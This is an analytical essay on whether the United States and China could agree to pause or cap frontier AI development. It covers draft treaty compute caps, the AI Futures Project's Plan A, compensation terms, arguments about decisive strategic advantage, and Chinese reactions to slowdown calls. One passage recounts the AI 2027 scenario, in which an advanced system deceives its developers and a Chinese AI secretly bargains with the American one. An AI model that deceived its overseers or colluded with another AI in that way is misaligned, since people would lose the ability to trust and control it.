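The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Anyone with more than sixteen H100s would have to put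 the chips in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days.

The cap is low even by Chinese standards. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times as much compute as the cap allows, and Epoch estimates that Moonshot used four times the cap for Kimi K2 Thinking. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025, and their owners could keep running them. But the draft limits further training of an old model to 10²³ operations, so China could do little to bring its existing models up to the American level. In the short run, the draft therefore comes close to a freeze in place.

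Even so, Scher and colleagues list among the costs of their plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This makes sense over a longer period, since the lead is valuable mainly because American laboratories can keep training better models than anyone else, and the draft would end that. Both countries would train at the same small scale with the same approved methods. Each would also have a veto on the Executive Council governing the agreement, whatever the gap between them.

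Under the chip rules, sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead, which would undo much of the present American export policy and let China narrow the compute gap by buying chips. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole council, so the United States could block them. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years, but a country that built up its own factories and then left the agreement could produce chips for many years afterwards. The draft would also restrict research into chip fabrication and better chip designs. If this covered a Chinese factory learning to do what Taiwanese factories already do, the draft would keep China behind in chip manufacturing while giving up the American lead in models.

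### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story of what the AI Futures Project thinks governments should do. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in catastrophe. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence indefinitely but can delay it until the world is ready. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, explained the reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He and his colleagues put the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5 to 20 percent.

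Plan A has a decade of slowed development that includes a pause. In the story, an American president becomes alarmed in the late 2020s and proposes joint regulation to China. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move the chips into data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s they train more capable systems under a common ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of Plan A's writing, explains that both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the best human experts, and stay there until about 2040, or longer if nobody has worked out how to make a superintelligence safe.

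MIRI treats the loss of the American lead as a cost, but Kokotajlo wants it to happen. One of his principles is to let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier, because he fears that a few executives or one president could otherwise control the most powerful systems. Two of the plan's other rules would bring this about. The ban on very fast progress would stop the leader from pulling far ahead, and laboratories would have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, while keeping customers' data private and the models secure. Astral Codex Ten describes the result as an "enforced tie" that favours China, since China is currently losing.

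The United States would give up the most under the publication rule. In *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, an employee of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, welcomes the rule because outside scientists could see at once whether a company was doing something unsafe. The employee also concedes that the United States would have to give up "a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead against China". The companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets. The plan's limits on compute would probably shrink the American advantage further.

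The plan is also meant to prevent a new economic gap. If two economies started at the same size and AI made one grow by 150 percent a year and the other by 100 percent, the faster one would be about nine times the size of the other after ten years, enough to crush its rival. In the story, governments cap growth at one doubling a year by trading permits for compute.

A deal's terms could let each side destroy the compute the other has built since signing if the deal fails. 80,000 Hours reports two ways to arrange this. Chips could need a regular code from the rival country to keep working, or each country could put its new data centres where the rival could seize them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo's reason for such terms is that compute would have grown during the deal, so a renewed race would otherwise run much faster than the old one.

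Destroying the new data centres would restore only part of the gap. It would return the two countries to something like their old shares of compute, which favours the United States. But nobody can unpublish a decade of research, and Chinese laboratories would have learned to build models as good as the American ones. The risk that the agreement fails is serious. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own analysis gives it a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

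The threat of destruction may also favor China. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the possibility that China would gain by destroying everyone's chips, because its economy depends on them less than the American economy does. Beijing could then be tempted to use the threat in a dispute unrelated to AI, and American officials who foresaw this would have a reason to refuse the deal. This objection becomes stronger as the American share of compute grows.

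According to the same critique, Plan A has no settled way to decide what the two sides may do. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree. Practices are banned when most countries think them unsafe, with votes "weighted by bargaining clout". Even if the two countries' models were equally capable, the country with more compute would therefore have more influence over the ceiling. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure and that even a loose arrangement improves on the present one. That is fair, but before opening its data centres, a trailing state would probably want to know how the ceiling would rise.

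### Terms that could buy consent

With any of these designs, at least one government would lose something, and it would want compensation.

One way to offset the gap is to set unequal limits, as the naval powers did for warships in 1922. The United States could keep a larger allowance of chips while both countries obeyed the same cap on the size of a training run. American companies could then serve more customers without building more dangerous models. Unequal ceilings on capability would be harder to defend, because a system that people cannot control is just as dangerous if it is American. Friedman warns that Beijing would see any deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as "technologically enforced containment". The limits could also favour China, letting it build data centres up to an agreed share while American construction stopped, but American companies would bitterly oppose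 that.

Plan A compensates the trailing state by letting it catch up. This requires little of the trailing state and addresses its fear of being locked in behind. The objection is that it permanently erases the American lead and leaves more contenders if the deal collapses. One or two American companies might be close to superintelligence when the halt begins, and laboratories in several countries could be equally close when it ends. Kokotajlo would answer that a single winner is also dangerous, and that destroying new compute would slow every contender. His answer addresses concentrated power better than American security, because an official who trusts the American system more than the Chinese one will not see a tie as a safeguard. A slowly rising ceiling would weaken the objection, because the United States would give up its lead over several years and could stop doing so if China cheated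 early on.

Washington could also offer access to chips or models. Legal sales would make a halt easier to verify, because they leave records. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could ruin a deal both sides wanted, because the Chinese government might not know where all its chips are and so could not prove it had declared them. He would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them. Anthropic would instead tighten the controls to lengthen the American lead, and it thinks a longer lead would help American efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

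Access to models is easier to give, since the owner can keep the model on its own servers and withdraw the service. In Plan A, people everywhere can use the new systems but nobody can download them. The leading state would still risk a Chinese laboratory distilling a model it can query, and the trailing state would depend on a service its rival could cut off. Friedman thinks China's leaders might fully understand the risks of AI and still prefer a weaker system of their own to a share in a stronger one that exposed their research and limited their armed forces.

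Shared benefits raise similar doubts. Plan A offers other countries a share of the wealth AI produces, and data centres on their territory, in return for obeying the rules. A similar payment could compensate a trailing state for accepting a lower limit, and even a small share would be worth a great deal if AI made the world economy double every year. But the trailing state would accept its limits now and receive most of the money later, from a country that might by then have no need to pay. American companies would own much of the wealth, and Congress would have to agree to give some of it to China.

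The trailing state could also offer concessions in return for a halt that closed the gap. China could open its data centres to inspection, account for smuggled chips, stop its companies from distilling American models, or put Huawei and its chip factories under joint audit. Outside AI, it could offer access to rare earths, which many industries need and whose supply it dominates. The United States would most want openness, but Friedman considers the Chinese state badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of anything connected with its military. Trade concessions would be easier for Beijing, but they would not show that it was obeying the halt, and either side could withdraw them in the next tariff dispute.

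Friedman would start with small, reversible exchanges, such as some relief from export controls in return for managed access to declared civilian data centres. Even these would be easier for China to reverse, because it could bar inspectors in a day, while the United States could not take back the chips it had delivered.

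## When a lead makes the leading state refuse, and when it lets it stop

Most of those designs would reduce the United States' lead, so its willingness to accept a halt depends partly on what people in Washington think the lead is for. Those who see AI as a race that only one country can win will want to keep going, while those who see the lead as spare time might use some of it to slow down or stop.

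### The case for refusing

The case for refusing a halt begins with the claim that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The country ahead today is the most likely to get there first. A halt would take away its chance at that advantage, so on this argument the leading state should refuse, and the further ahead it is, the more it would lose by agreeing.

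The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using it to mean technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". He did not think the first project to reach superintelligence would automatically gain one. It would depend on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the leader's head start. If this transition took days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would probably finish before its nearest rival had begun. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. With an American lead of six to eight months, the outcome is hardest to predict if the transition takes about a year.

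Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into a policy argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which reportedly found many readers in Washington. He wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the reasoning before arguing against it. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems at least as capable as the best humans in every intellectual field. The argument is that large numbers of these systems could do most of a country's work and speed up its research, giving it an economic and technical lead that would then become a military one. It also assumes that the other country is racing or soon will be, since otherwise the leading state would have no reason to hurry.

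Vice President JD Vance gave a hesitant version of this argument in May 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him about pausing AI development. Vance said he did not know whether the United States should pause, because China might continue and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. Two months later the administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

Trump usually sounds more confident. In April 2026 he said that China badly wanted to lead in AI but would not be able to "as long as we're smart" (Newsmax, 2026). In August he said that whoever wins the AI race wins (Dincel, 2026, *Trump says 'can't let China beat us' at AI, crypto*). By late September he was saying that a country could only win or lose, not come second, according to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets.

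Trump gave his fullest answer in a *60 Minutes* interview with Douthat, broadcast on 8 November, five days after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). He said that he did not mind guardrails but opposed rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). When Douthat reminded him that some industry leaders give AI a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, Trump replied that the risk was less real than people said and that the Justice Department could manage it (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*). Douthat also asked whether competition with China justified the risk, and Trump said that Beijing would build the technology anyway.

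That last answer is an argument against the US stopping alone. It does not apply to a halt that also binds China, unless Trump also thinks that China would cheat and that American inspectors would miss it. The same is true of Vance's worry. Trump also said China was about a year behind, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. If he is right, American companies could accept rules that delayed them by several months and still be ahead.

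Some supporters of an American lead do not expect a sudden winner. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid leap to superintelligence had proved wrong, because the best models were close in performance and companies kept overtaking one another. On that view, a lead in AI matters mainly for markets and standards. The United States would then lose money and influence in a halt, and it can bargain over those more easily than over its survival. But people who hold this view also have much less reason to want a halt.

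### Whether the advantage is real

Security justifies refusing a halt only if superintelligence would let the leading state overwhelm a rival that is only slightly behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability in numbered levels. A country at level 30 might well overwhelm one at level 15, but it is much less obvious that it could overwhelm one at level 29. A rival a few months behind would be close to level 29, unless AI was improving extremely fast.

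Military strength also depends on things that a better model cannot supply at once, such as large numbers of drones and other weapons. Robots that could build these quickly do not yet exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI may be slow to produce military dominance, drawing on work by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on how earlier general-purpose technologies affected war.

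Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, reached a similar view in a 2025 paper on AGI and national security. They noted that new technology rarely produces a weapon that changes the balance of power at once, and that how well a country adopts an invention usually matters more than who made it first. But they did not rule out such a weapon, and raised the possibility of a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not respond in kind.

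China's nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to American domination, but AI could weaken their deterrent effect. It could help a country find its rival's missiles and submarines, or disable the systems that command them, so that a first strike would carry less risk of retaliation. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND warned that the mere belief that a rival could do this might undermine deterrence. Pursuing an advantage is therefore dangerous even if nobody obtains one, because a government that thinks it is about to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centres first.

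### Whether it would come in time

People who expect a decisive advantage answer the point about levels 29 and 30 by arguing that AI systems will increasingly do AI research themselves, so that each generation helps build the next one faster. In such an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could become enormous before the trailing state had time to respond.

There is now some evidence for the first part of this. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment by Tom Cunningham and three colleagues of Anthropic's research. According to the show notes for Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, it found that progress was running at about twice the earlier rate, with roughly 80 percent of that due to AI. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecast of an intelligence explosion back to 2027.

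If every American laboratory doubled its speed and no Chinese one did, a gap worth seven months of progress at the old speed would be worth 19 after a year. The calendar lag would be only nine and a half months, because the leader would be moving faster. The lead would have grown, but an explosion would require the speed to keep rising. Some researchers doubt that it would, because each further improvement may be harder to find than the last. Chinese laboratories would also speed up, since they can use their own AI systems for research and distil American ones.

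China could also steal American models. In another RAND study, from 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues sort AI companies' defences into five levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies at level two or three and thought they could not reach four or five within months. A thief who obtained the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could erase much of an American lead in a day if Chinese engineers could run the model and improve it. Better AI might strengthen the defences, but nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more. For the advantage to belong to the United States, people there would also still have to be able to control the system.

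Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts as a game between two countries. The numbers below show only the order of a country's preferences, with higher numbers better.

| Outcome for one country | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival does not | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
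| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the left-hand column, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both countries would prefer that neither raced. In the right-hand column, racing is no better than restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but these payoffs support that conclusion less than it seems, because a distrustful government would still race. The two players are also identical, which describes the United States and China poorly because the country in front has a better chance of winning.

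Their argument that each country influences the other is more persuasive. Announcing a race convinces a rival that one is under way, and offering a verified limit gives the rival another choice. In mid-2025 they did not think a race had begun, partly because governments were spending little on frontier systems and many of the best models were open. The point about open models is weaker now that some Chinese companies are keeping their best models to themselves.

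A decisive advantage therefore seems possible with a lead of six to eight months, but far from assured. An official may still refuse to accept even a small chance of Chinese domination. That is a good reason not to stop alone, but a weaker reason to refuse a halt that would also stop China, because such a halt would reduce that chance.

### Spending the lead on safety

Some of the people who most want a long American lead want it so that the United States can slow down. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of two months, unlike one of two years, would leave no margin for safety. Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*.

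Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the plan most clearly in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He would deny China advanced chips and chipmaking machines for a few years, so that democratic countries could use some of the time gained to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish first. He therefore sees tighter export controls and slower American development as parts of one policy, though they can look like opposites. Anthropic adds that in a neck-and-neck race, companies rush out models with less testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

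A lead in AI can give software companies time to fix security bugs before hackers have a comparable model. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, including the makers of the Firefox browser, who used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Going by the British tests of hacking skill, such a head start over Chinese open models lasts roughly four to seven months.

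More time can also help with the harder problem of controlling the systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use the systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them. They add that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one. A lead makes it easier for the developer to act on a failed test.

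There is a case for saving the lead for later. Safety researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones, and capable systems can themselves help with the research. A month of delay might therefore be worth more when dangerous systems are close than it is today. Amodei seems to favour waiting. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed tests like those for aircraft, with a government power to block unsafe models, and left tougher measures for a time when AI might be more like nuclear material. But a government that waits might not recognise when dangerous systems are close, or might find that China has caught up in the meantime.

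By September he wanted to begin. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, then coordination within the industry on the speed of development, then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, the news agency ANI reported, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators take up little of a company's time, so one laboratory can accept them alone. But a laboratory that slowed down alone would lose ground to other American laboratories long before it lost any to China. Because several competing companies hold the national lead, using it to slow down takes a law or an agreement between them. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has publicly asked Anthropic whether it wants to pace.

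### How much of a lead a country can spend

A government cannot use its whole lead for safety, because its estimate of the gap may be wrong and it will want some margin left at the end. Suppose the best estimate is seven months and the true figure could be three months lower, which is a modest allowance when estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from two months to eight. If Washington also insists on staying three months ahead, it has one month to use. With an 18-month lead and the same two deductions, it would have 12 months, so a lead about two and a half times as long would give it 12 times as much time for safety.

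A one-month lead is enough to delay a release while testers examine a model, but researchers could hardly expect to solve a difficult control problem in that time. A thin lead therefore allows precautions that take days or weeks, but for anything longer the leading state needs China to slow down too. A longer one-sided pause would also depend on how fast China could advance without a leader to follow.

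The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* shows what slowing with a thin lead might involve. In its non-catastrophic ending, the leading American company finds signs that its most advanced system has been deceiving it, stops using that system, and goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can follow. China's best laboratory is only about two months behind, so the president gives the company much of its American competitors' computing power to keep it from falling back. The Americans regain control of their AI and stay in front, but the Chinese system remains untrustworthy and makes a secret bargain with the American one. The AI Futures Project does not recommend this course, which depends on good luck and an emergency seizure of compute. The safety work also protects only the country that does it.

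There is also reason to doubt that a government would use a longer lead to stop. The people Qian asked in Washington could not say how big a lead would be enough. Unless someone names a figure in advance, each new month of lead can become a reason to seek another. Chip controls, the main tool for lengthening the lead, also give Beijing reason to think the United States is trying to win, which makes a later agreement harder.

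### Three kinds of leader

A lead has different effects on a leader who expects to win, one who fears being overtaken and one who fears the technology itself.

| The leader's main belief | With a wide lead | With a narrow lead | Easiest halt to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are going to win" | Refuses, because victory looks close | Refuses until victory looks doubtful | Almost none |
| "They may overtake us" | Feels little need to bargain | Takes an interest if the terms keep the rival behind | A freeze in place, with limits on chips |
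| "Nobody may be able to control this" | Starts slowing alone and seeks a deal | Needs a deal first | Any that inspectors can verify |

Of the three kinds of leader, Trump's public statements best fit the one who expects to win. In an interview after late July, when Kimi K3 was already out, he said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" (Washington Examiner, *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*). In September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". He does talk about being overtaken, but mostly as a reason not to regulate American companies, and he has shown no interest in a freeze that would hold China where it is.

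His chip policy is less consistent. In November 2025 he said that only the United States would get the most advanced chips, according to The Washington Times (2025). A month later he allowed H200 sales to China for a share of the revenue. That trade is much easier to explain if he felt sure of winning than if he seriously feared being overtaken. The November 2026 rule on rented chips suggests more anxiety, at least in the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's wish to share testing methods while staying ahead is compatible with either confidence or fear.

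There is much less evidence of a government that fears the technology. The best evidence is Trump's "too super" remark of 20 November. Twelve days earlier he had said only that the risks were manageable. The Indian Express article *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* noted that he had previously preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves, and that it was unclear how much regulation he would now accept. No American policy so far has slowed AI development to make it safer.

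Congress may push Trump further. He told CBS that he would work with the Democrats on safeguards, and they will control both houses from January. Some of them want far more than he has offered. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar published the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

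## Whether the trailing state sees inferiority or relief

Beijing would also have to agree to a halt, and it would be judging the terms as the trailing state. Chinese leaders might see a deal that locked in their inferiority just as their companies were catching up, or they might see a way out of a race they expected to lose. In public, Chinese officials and commentators nearly always take the first view. The second comes mostly from Americans reasoning about what China ought to want.

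### How China answered the September slowdown call

The best evidence dates from September 2026, after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed it. Chinese commentators focused on what Amodei had written about China. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wanted Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies that use data centres abroad. He also thought democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead.

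Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, replied the next day with an editorial accusing Amodei of wanting to choke Chinese AI to widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown with Beijing, as reported in ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). The editorial is roughly right about the order, since he wants tighter export controls now and a global agreement later. It leaves out his reason, which is that a longer lead would give American laboratories time for safety work.

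Several experts went further and argued that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were after the same thing. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who thought American companies wanted everyone else to slow down because staying ahead had become harder. He predicted that none of them would slow down themselves. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

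Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, said that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" (Global Times, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, described the slowdown call as an attempt to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers (Global Times, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026). In the same article, Liu Dian of Fudan pointed to safety tests and outside audits, which established companies can afford more easily than newcomers. On this account, a rule that applied equally to everyone could still favour whoever was ahead when it took effect.

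Global Times chooses which experts to quote, so their agreement is weak evidence of a consensus in China. They were also responding to a slowdown that American companies would design, combined with export controls aimed at China. Beijing would almost certainly reject that package, but it differs from a verified halt on equal terms, which nobody had offered. The suspicion is not unique to China. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, called the slowdown proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competitors.

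The Chinese Foreign Ministry's first answer was short and hostile. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Bloomberg then asked the ministry to clarify, and asked whether AI might help people make biological weapons. In a milder second answer, Guo spoke of strengthening safeguards promptly to prevent AI "from getting out of control", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*.

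Chinese regulators share some of Amodei's concerns. On the same day as Guo's first answer, an official standards body published an AI safety framework that described a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better ones. The framework also said people should watch whether the technology might escape human control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. So Beijing could attack the American proposal for its treatment of China while accepting part of the reasoning behind it.

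In 2026 Chinese officials opposed containment and made a claim to development on behalf of poorer countries as well as China. In April, after American accusations that Chinese companies had stolen from AI laboratories, Guo told Washington to "stop technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). In July his colleague Lin Jian opposed "technological blockades". That month Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, and he called for AI that was open as well as "secure and controllable".

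A halt agreed between Washington and Beijing would fit badly with China's public position on AI. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports China's view that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that no single country can find effective solutions alone. China has also told other governments that everyone should share in AI, so signing a limit that left them all further behind than itself would be awkward. It might present the halt as a safety measure open to every country, but it could hardly accept terms that Americans described as keeping China in its place.

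### Why a freeze costs most to a country that is catching up

Whether a freeze harms the trailing state depends less on the current gap than on how the gap would have changed without the freeze. In the earlier example, the trailing state's best model is six points behind. If its leaders expected to draw level in three years, a three-year freeze would deny them a six-point gain. If they expected the gap to stay the same, the freeze would not change their relative position. If they expected the gap to double, the freeze would spare them from falling another six points behind.

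A shrinking gap could make a halt more or less likely. American officials might worry more about being overtaken and become readier to talk, but Chinese officials would have more reason to think that waiting would favor them, and so to refuse a freeze.

The forecast also depends on how far ahead the Chinese government looks. China's best chance of changing the balance is to make its own advanced chips, which will take years. If Huawei falls further behind Nvidia in 2027, as the analysis Anthropic cites suggests, China's near-term prospects look poor. A two-year pause in training larger models might then suit Beijing, because the United States could not use its extra compute to build better models while Chinese factories kept improving.

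A halt lasting decades, particularly one with the restrictions on chip research that Scher and colleagues propose, would close off the route by which China might one day catch up in compute. Beijing would therefore care about when a halt ended and whether it covered chip factories, perhaps more than about the exact level of the training cap.

### The case for relief

The argument for relief starts from a premise shared by Americans who want to race, that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. If that is true, the country in second place is on course to be dominated, however fast its own models improve. A halt would remove that danger. Even if it froze the gap in place, China's inferiority would be bearable and it would keep its independence, which is much better than losing outright. A larger American lead strengthens this reason to accept a halt, because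 China has less chance of winning if the race continues.

The AI Futures Project comes close to making this argument, since its plan would enforce a tie, which should appeal to the side now losing. Kokotajlo has also given a reason that applies especially to the weaker country. On 80,000 Hours, he listed world war among the five main dangers of superintelligence, because the balance of power would swing wildly towards whichever nation built it first. But he was explaining why the plan would be good for the world, and did not claim to know how Beijing would see it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies mainly on a different danger, that a superintelligence nobody controlled would kill people in every country, including the one that built it.

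The argument that China would see a halt as a relief is therefore an inference by outsiders. None of the Chinese scholars whom Global Times quoted in September made it. Their silence is weak evidence against it, since a scholar who said publicly that China was going to lose would contradict the official message that the gap is closing and weaken the government's bargaining position.

Some Chinese statements come close to treating a halt as a relief. Xin warned against a winner-takes-all approach because it would make common rules harder to build. China Daily's editorial on the slowdown call, otherwise scathing, said that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", a line that Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes. Both arguments concern risks the two countries share, and neither mentions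 sparing China a defeat.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. He expects AI to match him at this work within a year. In a 13 September post that spread widely in China, he wrote that slacking off would achieve nothing because other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu was writing about his own job and competition between companies, but he sounds like someone who might welcome an agreement that stopped everybody. A halt that left Anthropic in front would probably not relieve him, because he also wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

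### Four beliefs that would decide it

Two of the beliefs concern the race itself, and they combine as follows.

| China's leaders expect | Second place is bearable | Second place is ruinous |
|---|---|---|
| To catch up | They refuse a freeze and see little need for a halt | They keep racing, or accept a common ceiling that they can reach |
| To fall further behind | They accept a freeze if it costs little | They welcome almost any halt that truly stops the United States |

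Public confidence and private judgment seem to differ on whether the gap will close. Ma told Global Times that the United States would not constrain China's progress, while the heads of Chinese laboratories have sounded much less sure. Researchers at Fudan University think Washington is selling China some chips to keep the market, but denying China a stable supply of advanced compute that could help narrow the gap. If Beijing shares that view, it should expect the shortage to last until Chinese factories can make enough advanced chips.

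It is harder to judge from outside whether second place would be ruinous for China. China has nuclear weapons and the world's largest manufacturing industry, and it has often prospered with technologies that others invented. Its commentators treat the American idea of a single winner as zero-sum thinking. However, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay critical of American policy, predicted that neither government would let the other reach AGI first without some response. It said that officials in Beijing knew of the decisive-advantage argument but had probably not thought through its implications. A government in that position could change its mind quickly. Trump's repeated claim that whoever wins AI wins gives Beijing a reason to do so, because the claim suggests that the United States would take advantage of a victory.

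There is also some doubt that China is racing for superintelligence. The Cairo Review essay describes the leading Chinese developers as civilian companies, all working on civilian uses, with little or no connection to the military. Government policy largely fits this picture. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the final aim was superintelligence.

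If the Chinese government mainly wants AI to be widely used, a cap on the size of training runs would do China little harm, because existing models could still spread through factories, hospitals and offices. A cap on chips would do much more harm, because serving a model to hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of computing power. China would also feel less relief at a halt, because it would gain nothing from leaving a race it was not in. It would still gain from stopping the Americans if it thought they were close to something dangerous.

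Finally, Beijing would have to believe that Washington would keep its word, and recent experience gives it little reason to. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to satisfy earlier American rules. Washington blocked its sale anyway in April 2025, then allowed it again within months. In December Trump approved the much stronger H200, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the renting of chips abroad. American officials had reasons for each change, but a Chinese negotiator would still conclude that complying with one limit does not prevent a stricter one later.

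Inspections could show China that American laboratories were obeying the halt, but they could not stop a later president from leaving the agreement with several times as many chips as China had. The trailing state would therefore probably want something it could keep if the deal collapsed, such as better chips or published research, in addition to a promise.

### What China can do without a deal

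Beijing's terms for a halt also depend on how well it could do without one. Its easiest alternative is to continue as a fast follower, staying a few months behind the American laboratories and spending a fraction as much. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing the United States would slow China too. He now favors having Washington regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

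That sequence has an attraction for Beijing that Kokotajlo may not intend. If American companies slowed down under American law, China would have a chance to catch up without conceding anything, even if its own progress also slowed. The more Beijing expects Washington to restrain itself, the less it should offer for a treaty.

A trailing country can also compete by releasing models with open weights. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, according to its spring 2026 report, which Global Times cites. That was more than the American share. Developers had also built over 113,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads are a poor measure of revenue or ability, and many come from hobbyists. Still, a free model that is nearly as good as the best limits what American companies can charge and gives foreign developers a reason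 to build on Chinese technology.

A halt could take this option away. In Plan A nobody may download the new systems, and Bessent wants the current talks to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Such rules would mainly restrict Chinese companies, because the leading American models are already closed, though Washington might think of the rules as ordinary safety measures. China could ask for an exemption for models well below the agreed ceiling. If the Americans refused, China would probably want something in exchange, most obviously relief from export controls.

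China could also wait. Its chip factories might improve, American companies might struggle to raise money for data centres, or a new Congress might restrain them. Waiting would do China little harm if AI takes many years to transform military power, but it could be disastrous if an American laboratory set off an intelligence explosion in the meantime. If the compute gap kept widening, Beijing would also have to negotiate later from a weaker position.

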